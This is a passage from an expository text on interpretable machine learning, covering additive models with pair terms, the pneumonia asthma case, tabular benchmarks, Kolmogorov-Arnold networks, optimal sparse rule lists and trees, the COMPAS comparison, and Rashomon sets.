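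With p = 2, halving the error for an arbitrary function takes 64 times as many examples when there are 20 inputs and 67 million times as many when there are 100. For an additive function, it takes 2.4 times as many in both cases. More inputs still add some error, because each curve has its own, but this error grows roughly in proportion to d rather than exponentially.

If the target is not additive, more data bring the fitted curves closer to the best additive approximation but do not reduce that approximation's error. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that additive models will be accurate on every target. Whether they scale depends on how much of the target's variation comes from interactions between inputs.

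### When two inputs have to agree

The loss can be total, as it was for the window that one-input fuzzy rules could only leave half open. Suppose a bank predicts card fraud from two facts: whether a payment is made at home or abroad, and whether the customer's phone is at home or abroad. The four combinations are equally common, and these are their rates of fraud:

| | Phone at home | Phone abroad |
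|---|---|---|
| Payment at home | 2% | 18% |
| Payment abroad | 18% | 2% |

The average fraud rate is 10% for payments at home and for payments abroad, and it is also 10% for each of the two positions of the phone. Both curves are therefore flat, and the best additive model gives every payment a 10% risk. Yet some payments are nine times as risky as others, and a model could distinguish them by considering the payment's location and the phone's position together.

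Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced a remedy, GA²M, in *Accurate intelligible models with pairwise interactions*. GA²M adds terms of the form f_ij(x_i, x_j), which each depend on two inputs. In the bank's model, one such term subtracts 8 percentage points when payment and phone agree and adds 8 when they differ. With this term, the model reproduces the table exactly. A reader can inspect such terms as small tables or, for numerical inputs, as heat maps.

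To select which pairs to include, the program first fits the one-input curves, then tests every pair on the remaining errors. For each pair, it cuts each input's range in two, averages the errors in each of the four quarters, and calculates how much these averages would improve the fit. In the bank's data the averages are −8 and +8, so the test finds the pair even though neither input is useful alone. The program then fits full terms only for the highest-ranking pairs.

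This selection is necessary because the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 1,000 inputs has 1,000 curves and 499,500 possible pairs. At ten seconds each, a reader could look through the curves in under three hours, but the pairs would take about 35 working weeks. Pair terms also miss some interactions. If fraud depended on whether an odd number of three facts were true, every curve and every pair term would be flat. Capturing that pattern would require a three-way term, and 1,000 inputs have 166,167,000 possible triples.

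Pair terms also make the single curves harder to interpret. A modeller can move part of an age curve into a term for age and blood pressure without changing any prediction, so the age curve has no fixed shape until the modeller adopts a convention. One common convention requires each pair term to average zero along each of its inputs, which leaves as much as possible in the single curves.

### Correlated inputs and unstable curves

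Even a model without pair terms can be misleading when its inputs are correlated. Suppose every customer in a lender's data opened a first credit account at the age of 20, so the length of a customer's credit history is always age minus 20. Suppose also that risk falls by one point with each year of age. An additive model can assign the whole effect to age and leave the history curve flat, or assign it all to history and leave the age curve flat. It can also add a point for each year of age and subtract two for each year of history. With suitable constants, all three models make identical predictions for every customer in the data, but the age curve falls in the first, stays flat in the second and rises in the third.

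The two versions give different scores to new kinds of customer. For a 60-year-old immigrant with a five-year credit history, the first version gives the score of a typical 60-year-old and the second gives that of a typical 25-year-old, a difference of 35 points.

Statisticians call this problem concurvity. Real inputs rarely match so exactly, but if they are close, chance variation in the sample can determine which curve receives the effect. Retraining on slightly different data can then change the explanation while the accuracy stays the same. Wide tables are especially prone to this, since an input is more likely to have near-duplicates among 1,000 columns than among ten.

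The curves also depend on the training method. Some methods favour sparse models and tend to keep one of two similar inputs, whereas boosting in small steps tends to divide the effect between them. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) found that different training methods could reach similar accuracy on the same data with noticeably different curves. They also found that models using few inputs could miss patterns that matter for rare groups of people. Although a curve always shows accurately what the model computes, it may misrepresent how the input relates to the outcome in the real world.

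### The pneumonia study

The best-known case for additive models comes from medicine. In the 1990s, an American research project trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one data set, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

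The project nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients, because a rule-learning program trained on the same data had produced the rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real and arose because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. But a hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to send home would withhold the care that had kept the risk low. The researchers could have corrected the asthma effect in the neural network, but they worried more about similar mistakes that no rule had revealed.

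Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with 46 inputs each. About 11% of the patients had died. They also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, from a much larger data set with 3,956 inputs and nearly 200,000 patients for training. These are the ranking scores:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return within 30 days |
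|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The additive models matched the black boxes on both tasks. Most of the gain over logistic regression came from fitting curves, and pair terms added less than half a percentage point, so these data contained few interactions that helped prediction.

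The pneumonia model contained the same asthma effect, and this time the researchers could see it in the model itself. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. Doctors could remove such a term or redraw its curve before using the model. An accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care. The curves alone were not enough to identify the cause, which required knowing how hospitals treat asthma.

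An edit is less reliable when inputs are correlated. If the data also list asthma medicines, deleting the asthma term leaves part of the effect in the curves for those medicines. Retraining the model without the asthma column may move more of the effect into those curves.

The model for the larger task had nearly 4,000 curves, too many to study one by one, so Caruana and colleagues looked at individual patients and sorted the terms by how much each contributed to that patient's risk. This makes a single prediction easy to follow, but a misleading curve may go unnoticed until it ranks high for a patient whom someone happens to review.

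### How additive models compare on tables

Broader comparisons help show whether the hospital results are typical. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model extensively, with 68,500 runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability for tabular data. This refutes the claim that only black boxes can be accurate, but black boxes could still be somewhat more accurate on average.

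The study by Billa and colleagues, published in January 2026, covers many more data sets but compares interpretable models only with one another. It tested nine methods on 137 regression data sets, where the outcome is a number, and seven methods on 79 classification data sets, where the outcome is one of two categories. In regression, EBMs had the best average rank. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, ranked next, along with a neural additive method called IGANN and a sparse polynomial model. Linear models and single decision trees were in the lowest group. EBMs' lead over symbolic regression was small, and the two methods' raw scores did not differ significantly.

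In classification, EBMs kept a slight lead and naive Bayes did badly, but the other methods overlapped so much that Billa and colleagues found no stable order. Scoring the probabilities instead of the yes-or-no answers did not produce a clear ranking either. The researchers also tried to predict how hard each data set would be from properties such as its size, number of inputs and degree of nonlinearity. These properties explained 64% of the variation in difficulty for regression and 28% for classification. They suggest that regression results depend on how well a model fits the whole surface, while classification results depend on where it places a boundary and how well it calibrates its probabilities.

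Billa and colleagues found that EBMs tended to be less accurate on data sets with more inputs, especially when there were few examples per input, while linear models and symbolic regression were less affected. The results also differed from earlier work in which IGANN had outperformed EBMs. Billa and colleagues attribute this to the earlier experiments having set the number of EBM interactions to zero. If they are right, leaving out pairwise interactions was enough to change which method performed better.

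The most demanding comparison with black boxes is TabArena, a public leaderboard that its maintainers update as new methods appear. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets for it and kept 51, each with 500 to 250,000 training examples. They excluded tables made from images or other material for which specialised methods might be better. Methods receive Elo ratings, as chess players do, with an untuned random forest set at 1,000. A method with a 400-point lead over another should win on about ten data sets for each one it loses.

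From the launch in June 2025 to June 2026, the gap between EBMs and boosted trees narrowed, while foundation models moved far ahead. The later ratings in this table come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a summary of the official leaderboard. Every entry is a tuned ensemble except TabPFN version 3, which ran with its default settings.

| Method | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN (version 2, then version 3) | 1,414 | 1,673 |
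| LightGBM | 1,532 | 1,433 |
| CatBoost | 1,489 | 1,417 |
| EBM | 1,292 | 1,272 |
| Linear model | 919 | 962 |

Based on the 2026 ratings, an EBM should beat LightGBM on about 28% of data sets and TabPFN on about 9%. A method's rating depends on which other methods are in the pool, so the gaps between methods' ratings are more informative than changes in any one method's rating.

TabPFN is a tabular foundation model, a neural network that learns from a huge number of artificial tables before it sees the user's data. It then receives the user's labelled examples and the new cases, and predicts the answers without further training. These models are still improving quickly. In the end-of-October standings in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), Kumo-Tabular led with 1,957 points, while LightGBM had 1,410. If EBMs were still about 160 points behind LightGBM, they would beat the leader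 on fewer than two data sets in a hundred.

Elo ratings depend on how often a method wins, not by how much, so they can make a small but consistent disadvantage look large. Erickson and colleagues also measured how much lower the error of the best method was on each data set. At launch, it was on average 14.4% lower than the EBM's, 8.3% lower than LightGBM's and 30.6% lower than the linear model's. For an EBM with a ranking score of 0.900, a 14.4% lower error would mean a score of about 0.914. Some lenders would pay a great deal for that difference, while a hospital might prefer a model that lets it see the asthma effect.

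The gap seems to widen on larger data sets. In leaderboard files that Lennart Purucker posted in *New LBs*, EBMs were 149 points behind CatBoost over all 51 data sets, but 286 points behind on the 15 larger ones. This would be expected if black boxes use the extra examples to learn interactions that an EBM leaves out, although the ratings alone cannot establish the cause. The disadvantage may also be larger in regression than in classification. In an earlier set of ratings from the same files, EBMs were 181 points behind LightGBM on the 38 classification data sets, whereas the gap over all the data sets at launch was 240.

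The EBM entries were also less readable than the name implies. The rating of 1,292 belongs to an ensemble that averages the predictions of several EBMs with different settings, so a reader would have to inspect a set of curves for each. The best single setting scored 1,236, and even that entry averaged models trained on different parts of the data. EBMs had one small advantage at launch because the one-hour training limit did not stop their longest runs.

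*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced a second benchmark, BeyondArena, with 142 data sets, and found that tuned traditional methods still beat foundation models on very large tables and on grouped data, such as several records from each patient. BeyondArena also separates tables with few inputs from tables with many, so it would be a good test of how glass-box models scale. However, the BeyondArena results that Cheng and colleagues published cover 41 methods, and none is an EBM. The only additive models among them are linear, and these came last or close to last.

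### Pixels and words

Leaving out interactions reduces accuracy far more on raw images. Detecting an edge in a photograph requires comparing neighbouring pixels, just as detecting that a payment and a phone are in different places requires comparing their locations. If the dark side of the edge is equally often on the left and on the right, each pixel is dark half the time whether or not there is an edge, so the model's curve for that pixel is flat.

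Linear classifiers, the simplest additive models, show how large the loss in accuracy can be. *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Coates, Lee and Ng, 2011) lists 37.3% accuracy for raw pixels on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Guessing would give 10%, and the best neural networks now exceed 99%. Giving each pixel a curve instead of a single weight would make the model more flexible, but it still could not represent interactions between two pixels. Adding terms for pairs of inputs would allow this, but a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 input values and therefore 4.7 million possible pairs.

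Coates and colleagues raised the accuracy to 79.6% by having an algorithm learn 4,000 kinds of small image patch and telling the linear classifier where they occurred. The classifier still computed a sum, but over these learned features instead of pixels. An additive model can therefore work on images if another method first computes suitable features, and its readability then depends on whether people can understand them. Some recent language models take the same approach, using named concepts as the features.

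Additive models do much better on text when the task is narrow, because many words have a meaning of their own. "Dreadful" in a film review suggests a negative review almost regardless of the words around it. In *Baselines and Bigrams* (2012), Wang and Manning classified film reviews as positive or negative with a linear model that gives each word a weight, and it was right for 88.3% of them. When they added pairs of adjacent words, so that "not good" could have its own weight, accuracy rose to 91.2%. Large neural language models later passed 95% on the same reviews.

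But this success does not extend to general language use. A sum over single words gives "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score, so it cannot be used to tell who was hurt. Adding terms for adjacent word pairs would distinguish these two sentences, but would not capture a reference to something three paragraphs earlier. Gao and colleagues judge that additive models were effective for certain tasks but not expressive enough for complex language tasks. The additive form limits the range of tasks more than the number of inputs. Caruana and colleagues' model handled nearly 4,000 inputs well on a task that needed few interactions, whereas a sum over words can fail on a five-word sentence because its meaning depends on word order.

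### Stacking additive layers: Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

The Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, can recover interactions without listing them, because it feeds sums of curves into further curves. An ordinary neural network multiplies its inputs by learned weights and passes each sum through a fixed function. A KAN instead learns a separate curve for every connection, and its units only add the results. A single KAN layer with one output is an additive model without pair terms.

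Two layers are enough for the fraud example. The payment and the phone each count as +1 at home and −1 abroad. The first layer adds them, giving a sum s of +2 or −2 when they agree and 0 when they differ. The second layer applies the curve 18 − 8|s|, which gives 2% when they agree and 18% when they differ. This is easy to follow because s measures whether the two locations match.

The name comes from a theorem by the mathematicians Andrei Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. They proved that any continuous function of n inputs over a bounded range has the form

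f(x) = Σ_q Φ_q( Σ_p φ_q,p(x_p) ),

where p runs over the n inputs, q runs from 1 to 2n + 1, and every φ and Φ is a function of a single variable. Addition is thus the only operation that ever combines two inputs. For two inputs, the formula has 10 inner curves and 5 outer ones. For 1,000 inputs it has about 2 million, compared with 1,000 in an ordinary additive model.

The theorem is weaker support for readable networks than it appears. Its inner functions can be so jagged that nobody could learn them from data or make sense of their plots. Practical KANs use smooth curves, and may have more layers or a different number of units than the formula requires, so the theorem's exact guarantee doesn't apply to them.

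Stacking also makes an additive model harder to read. In a GAM, the age curve shows everything the model does with age. In a KAN, age is added into many sums with other inputs, and its effect depends on where each sum falls on the next layer's curves. Any curve can still be plotted, but after the first layer its horizontal axis is an unnamed mixture of inputs, like the intermediate values in a hierarchical fuzzy system. A modest KAN for 28 by 28 images, with 64 units in the middle and ten outputs, has 784 × 64 + 64 × 10 = 50,816 curves. Each curve has an exact mathematical role, but the number of curves and their unnamed inputs make the KAN about as hard to understand as an ordinary network.

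Small KANs are more promising. Gao and colleagues note that researchers can sometimes prune a trained KAN and replace its remaining curves with familiar functions, leaving a short formula. For example, a KAN can represent the product xy for positive inputs as exp(log x + log y), and someone who recognises the three curves can recover the multiplication. This suits scientific problems with few inputs and a compact law.

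Larger KANs have also been less accurate than standard networks so far. Hou and colleagues (2025), cited by Gao and colleagues, found that KANs often needed much more computation, trained less stably and performed worse than standard networks as the model or the number of inputs grew. *KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, 2024) compared the two using equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of computation. KANs represented symbolic formulas better, but standard networks generally did better on tabular data, images, text and audio.

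## Sparse rule lists, trees and scoring systems

Sparse models can include the interactions that additive models omit, and they stay readable because they are small. A decision tree with four leaves reproduces the card-fraud table exactly by splitting first on where the payment took place and then on where the phone is.

Sparsity means different things for different kinds of model. A sparse linear model gives most inputs a weight of zero. A sparse rule list has few rules, and the first rule that applies to a case decides the answer. A sparse decision tree has few leaves, the endpoints that hold its answers. A scoring system, such as the ten-line loan rule, is a sparse linear model whose weights are small whole numbers that people can add up in their heads. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites user studies in which people found trees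 with fewer leaves easier to understand.

### Error plus a penalty for size

To train a sparse model, a program looks for the model with the lowest value of

R = (share of training examples the model gets wrong) + λ × (size of the model)

where the size is the number of nonzero weights, rules or leaves. The penalty λ is the price of each one. With λ = 0.01, as Rudin explains, the builder would give up one percentage point of training accuracy to make the model one rule shorter.

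Suppose a lender has records of 100 borrowers, 30 of whom defaulted. Predicting that everyone will repay takes no rules and makes 30 errors. The best list with one rule makes 18 errors, the best with two makes 12, the best with three makes 9 and the best with four makes 8. These are the values of R for four different penalties:

| Penalty λ | No rules | 1 rule | 2 rules | 3 rules | 4 rules | Best length |
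|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.300 | 0.185 | 0.130 | 0.105 | 0.100 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 3 |
| 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1 |

The fourth rule prevents only one error in 100, so it is worth including only if a rule costs less than 0.01.

### Why the best sparse model is hard to find

The table assumes that someone has found the best list of each length, which is the difficult part. With 122 possible conditions, there are 1.8 million possible lists of three rules and 25 billion lists of five. There are about 8 trillion ways to choose five of 1,000 inputs for a linear model. A scoring system that gives each of 20 inputs a whole number of points from −10 to 10 has about 3 × 10^26 possible versions.

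Finding the best decision tree is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the problem's size. *Search Strategies for Optimal Classification and Regression Trees* (van der Linden, van den Bos and Demirović, 2026) traces this result to a 1976 proof.

Most software therefore builds trees greedily. CART, the standard method since 1984, picks the question that best separates the examples, then does the same within each branch. It is fast, but it can miss the solution to the fraud problem because neither question separates the cases on its own. Greedy trees can also be needlessly large. Rudin warns that such methods might use 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate.

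Estimates differ on how much accuracy trees lose when they are built greedily. Babbar and colleagues cite an average gap of one to two percentage points between greedy and optimal trees, with gaps of up to ten points on some data sets. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) reports that optimal trees with up to three questions per path were 5% more accurate than CART's on new examples.

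The lasso, a popular shortcut for fitting sparse linear models, penalises the total size of the weights instead of the number of nonzero weights. It is fast even with many thousands of inputs, but it does not always select the best set.

### How branch-and-bound shrinks the search

Branch-and-bound finds the best model without examining every candidate, by proving that whole groups of candidates cannot contain it. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, used this method in CORELS, a program that finds a rule list and proves that no other list has a lower R.

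CORELS builds lists one rule at a time from the top. Later rules cannot correct the errors of earlier ones, because the first rule that applies to a case determines its prediction. The errors so far plus the penalty for the rules so far are therefore a lower bound on R for every list that starts with the same rules.

In the lender's example with λ = 0.04, suppose the program has already found the two-rule list with R = 0.20. It then considers lists that begin with the rule "if the borrower is under 25, predict default". If this rule applies to 40 borrowers and is wrong about 17 of them, any list that begins with it has an R of at least 0.17 + 0.04 = 0.21, so the program can discard them all. With 50 possible rules and lists of up to five, this eliminates about 5.2 million lists.

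If the rule were wrong about only 13 borrowers, the bound would be 0.17 and the program would have to check the one-rule list. It could still discard every longer list, because a second rule would raise the bound to 0.21. It can also reject any rule that classifies fewer than four of the 100 cases, because such a rule could prevent at most three errors, worth 0.03, and would add a penalty of 0.04.

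A larger penalty λ thus makes the search faster as well as the model shorter. Angelino and colleagues ran CORELS on records of police stops in New York, with 46 possible conditions. With λ = 0.04, it took 0.6 seconds and produced two rules. With λ = 0.01, it took 70 seconds and produced three, and with λ = 0.0025, it took about 27 minutes and produced between six and ten. CORELS spent most of this time proving that its list was optimal. In the 70-second runs, it had found the best list after 0.008 seconds.

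Trees are harder to search than lists because every branch can grow. In *Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*, Hu, Rudin and Seltzer (2019) introduced what they call the first practical algorithm for finding optimal trees with yes-or-no inputs. Lin, Zhong and colleagues (2020) describe its successor, GOSDT, in *Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees*. GOSDT adds a penalty for each leaf and treats the two branches below a question as separate, smaller problems. It identifies each problem by the examples that reach it. Asking "under 25?" and then "male?" leads to the same young men as asking in the opposite order, so GOSDT needs to solve their part of the tree only once.

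Numerical inputs make the search much larger, since a tree can split between any two neighbouring values. One data set that van der Linden and colleagues use has 16 inputs but 211,966 distinct values, each of which adds a possible split. Allowing fewer split points makes the search faster but can exclude the best tree. Lin and colleagues constructed an example with two inputs in which a common way of limiting split points lowered the best possible accuracy from 93.5% to 92.2%.

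### The largest searches up to 2026

Programs can now find provably optimal trees for hundreds of thousands of examples, but only if the trees are shallow and there are few inputs. Van der Linden and colleagues tested their program, CODT, with a 15-minute limit per search. *A Moving-Horizon Approximate Branch-and-Reduce Method for Deep Classification Trees* (Zou, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that handles much larger data sets. It searches thoroughly for each question and uses greedy trees to estimate what would follow. The method guarantees the best tree only up to depth 2, where depth is the largest number of questions on any path.

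| Search | Examples | Inputs | Depth | Time | Proven optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Linden and colleagues | 1,941 | 27 | 3 | 6 seconds | Yes |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | 14,980 | 14 | 3 | 24 seconds | Yes |
| Van der Linden and colleagues | 245,057 | 3 | 4 | 230 seconds | Yes |
| Zou and colleagues | 11,000,000 | 28 | 8 | 21.8 hours | No |
| Zou and colleagues | 60,807,600 | 8 | 8 | 2.2 hours | No |

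Adding one more level of questions to a tree can prevent an algorithm from completing a proof. On the data set with 14,980 examples, CODT needed 24 seconds at depth 3 but could not finish within the limit at depth 4. GOSDT, which must convert every possible split into a separate yes-or-no input, ran out of memory on every data set at depth 3.

More inputs also slow the search, though less severely than in a fuzzy grid. *Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (Tu and Fan, 2026) gives an upper limit on the number of different combinations of answers a search may have to consider. At depth 4, this limit is about 64 million for 100 yes-or-no inputs and 664 billion for 1,000, so ten times as many inputs raise it about 10,000-fold. The exponent here is the depth, which the builder can keep small, rather than the number of inputs, as in a fuzzy grid.

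Even so, a factor of 10,000 is too much for most exact searches, and Babbar and colleagues report that exact methods struggle with hundreds or thousands of inputs. Their program, SPLIT, searches thoroughly near the top of the tree and greedily near the leaves, where a poor choice affects fewer examples. It is over 100 times faster than exact methods and loses very little accuracy. Tu and Fan instead search a small, changing set of inputs. They can prove that a tree is best for the current set, but not for all inputs.

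Losing the proof of optimality may matter little in practice. On 42 small data sets, Zou and colleagues compared their depth-3 trees with proven optimal trees and with CART's. Accuracy on new examples averaged 82.3% for their trees, 82.6% for the optimal ones and 81.4% for CART's.

A more thorough search can reduce accuracy on new examples when the tree is large. On 51 small data sets, Zou and colleagues' depth-8 trees fitted the training examples better than CART's (98.6% against 96.7%) but did worse on new ones (84.1% against 85.2%), because the extra questions had partly fitted chance patterns. A tree of depth 8 can also have up to 256 leaves, too many for most readers to take in.

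### The recidivism comparison

The best-known test of a sparse model against a black box concerns COMPAS, the secret tool for predicting re-arrest. Angelino and colleagues used records that the news organisation ProPublica had gathered on people in Broward County, Florida, who received a COMPAS score before trial in 2013 and 2014. Of the 6,907 people with complete records, 46% faced a new criminal charge within two years. With λ = 0.005, CORELS typically produced this list:

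- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three past offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three past offences, predict re-arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no re-arrest.

COMPAS gives scores from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted 5 or more as a prediction of re-arrest. They split the records into ten parts, trained CORELS on nine and tested both models on the tenth, and repeated this for each part. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%. Accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between test sets, so this difference doesn't show that either model is more accurate. Logistic regression, random forests and several other methods did not differ significantly either. An even shorter list that used only age and past offences was about as accurate.

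Short rules matched COMPAS here, but the test was not very demanding. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 54% of the time, and no method did much better than 66%, which suggests that these records contained little more that a complex model could use. CORELS also had the advantage of training on Broward County's own records, whereas experts had designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm. COMPAS draws on more than 130 pieces of information, but the random forest received only the few facts that CORELS used. A black box trained on all the survey answers might have been more accurate.

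ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated black defendants as likely to reoffend much more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. The CORELS lists have nearly the same pattern of errors without using race, and no optimal list included race even when it was available. The researchers point out that black defendants in these data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants.

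Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. This can be true even if the error rates differ. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend and 25 of 100 in another. In both groups, a model identifies 60% of those who will reoffend, and 60% of its warnings are correct. In the first group, 20 of its 50 warnings are wrong, so it wrongly flags 40% of the people who will not reoffend. In the second, 10 of its 25 warnings are wrong, so it wrongly flags about 13% of them. The same conflict between definitions of fairness arises with readable models, although people can at least see which facts produce the difference.

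Whether COMPAS itself uses race is also disputed. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the COMPAS scores and found that race still helped to predict them after accounting for age and criminal record. Rudin objects that COMPAS does not appear to be linear, so the linear model could have attributed part of age's effect to race. In Rudin's analysis, models that could use race predicted the scores about as well as models that could not. This does not settle how COMPAS works, because its formula is secret. All the rules in the CORELS list are visible, so readers can check directly whether it uses race.

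A short list also leaves less room for clerical errors. Rudin counts 137 entries that staff fill in by hand on each COMPAS survey. If 1% of entries are wrong, 75% of surveys contain at least one mistake. For a list that needs only age, sex and the number of past offences, the figure is 3%.

### A seizure score for hospital patients

Hospitals have adopted 2HELPS2B, a sparse scoring system that predicts seizures in critically ill patients. Seizures can damage the brain, and doctors detect them with an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity. Continuous EEG monitoring is expensive, so hospitals need to know which patients should have it. The score comes from an algorithm that minimises prediction error plus a penalty for each nonzero weight and allows only small whole numbers as weights.

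Brief rhythmic discharges on the EEG add 2 points. A previous seizure adds 1, as do four other EEG findings, such as epileptiform discharges, the abnormal spikes typical of epilepsy. A table converts the total into a risk:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of seizure | under 5% | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

These percentages follow the formula 1 / (1 + e^(3 − score)), so the system is a logistic regression with whole-number weights. A patient with brief rhythmic discharges and a previous seizure scores 3 and has a 50% risk.

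Rudin, who helped develop the score, reports that researchers validated it on a separate group of 2,111 patients from several hospitals and that it is as accurate as black-box models. In hospitals that used it, EEG monitoring time per patient fell by 63.6%, and staff could monitor 2.82 times as many patients. These changes show that the score is useful, but they do not measure how accurate its predictions are.

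The score is short partly because a specialist has already interpreted the EEG. An hour of recording from 20 electrodes, at 200 readings per second, contains 14.4 million numbers, and someone has to recognise the discharges in them before anyone can add up the points.

### A few inputs out of thousands

Sparse models can work with thousands of inputs if only a few of them matter. The number of examples needed to choose reliably among candidate models grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. There are about 166 million ways to choose three inputs from 1,000, and about 1.7 × 10^17 from a million. The logarithm of the second number is only about twice that of the first, so roughly twice as many examples are enough. However, finding the best three inputs among a million still takes much more computation than finding them among 1,000.

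As Angelino and colleagues recount, Goel and colleagues (2016) began with a regression on 7,705 variables that predicted whether officers would find a weapon during a police stop in New York. They reduced it to 98 variables, then to the three with the largest weights, and rounded those weights to whole numbers. A suspicious object scored 3 points, a suspicious bulge 1, and sights or sounds of criminal activity 1.

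Angelino and colleagues tested this three-variable rule and CORELS lists built from at most 28 conditions on 325,800 stops in which officers frisked or searched someone. About 3.3% of these stops uncovered a weapon. The CORELS lists that found the most weapons had about five rules and identified more than half of the weapons while selecting well under a quarter of the stops. The three-variable rule had to select over 30% of the stops to find a similar share. A few named facts therefore provided much of the useful information. The comparison did not include the full regression, however, so it does not show how much accuracy the other 7,702 variables would have added.

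No small set of pixels is likely to work in the same way. A tree of depth 8 uses at most eight pixel values to reach an answer, and a slight movement of the camera can change all eight. The linear classifier did poorly on the CIFAR-10 photographs even though it could use every pixel, and a sparse version could use only a few.

The number of inputs therefore matters less than whether a few meaningful ones are enough to predict the outcome. Whether an input is meaningful depends partly on the task. Single words are often informative in a narrow task such as classifying film reviews, although Rudin groups them with pixels as inputs that people cannot interpret individually. In the police data, "suspicious object" is informative because an officer has already judged what was at the scene. A photograph of the same scene would contain far more information, but nobody could identify a weapon from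 three of its pixels.

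## Why an accurate simple model often exists, and when it need not

*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a general reason to expect results like the rule list that matched COMPAS and the additive model that matched boosted trees on pneumonia. Many different models usually fit a data set about equally well, and if there are enough of them, some probably belong to a simpler class. Knowing that an accurate simple model probably exists helps in deciding whether to look for one, since the search can be slow.

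In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman named the first of these observations the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime.

### The Rashomon set and the Rashomon ratio

Let F be a class of models, L(f) the error of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest error. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within θ of the best:

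R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

The Rashomon ratio is the size of this set divided by the size of F. Size means the number of models if F is finite and volume if F is infinite.

Suppose a lender knows whether each of 100 past borrowers has ever paid late and whether their card balance is high. These two facts divide the borrowers into four groups of 25. Fifteen borrowers defaulted in the group with both a late payment and a high balance, and ten defaulted in each of the other groups. A model predicts default or repayment for each group, so there are 2^4 = 16 possible models.

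| When the model predicts default | Facts used | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Late payment and high balance | 2 | 40 |
| Late payment | 1 | 45 |
| High balance | 1 | 45 |
| Never | 0 | 45 |
| Both or neither | 2 | 45 |
| The other 11 models | 0 to 2 | 50 to 60 |

With a margin of 5 percentage points, the Rashomon set contains the first five models, and the ratio is 5/16, or 31%. The best model uses both facts, but three of the five use only one or none. With a margin of 4 points, the set contains only the best model, and the ratio falls to 6%. The result also depends on how the lender measures error, since the five-model set includes a model that never predicts default, which would be useless for deciding on loans.

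### From many good models to a simple one

The simplest version of the argument treats the simple class as a random sample from the complex one. If 1% of the complex models are good, a random sample of 526 has a 99.5% chance of including at least one good model. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that nobody picks a simple class at random. The random sample represents a simple class whose models are spread fairly evenly among the complex ones.

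Their main theorem replaces the random sample with two conditions. First, the loss must be smooth, meaning that if the outputs of two models differ by at most δ, their losses differ by at most K × δ for some fixed K. Second, every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model within distance δ.

Suppose we select as many models from the Rashomon set as possible, with every two more than 2δ apart. No simple model can be within δ of two of them, so each must have a different simple model within δ. There are therefore at least as many simple models with nearly the same accuracy as selected models. A larger Rashomon set usually allows a larger selection.

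The existence of an accurate simple model depends mainly on the second condition. The best complex model is in the Rashomon set, so it must have a simple neighbour. If K = 1 and δ = 0.03, that neighbour's loss is at most 0.03 higher, even if there are no other good models. A large Rashomon set offers more simple models to choose from, and when simple models are scattered, it is more likely to contain one by chance. But a large set does not help if every simple model is far from the good models.

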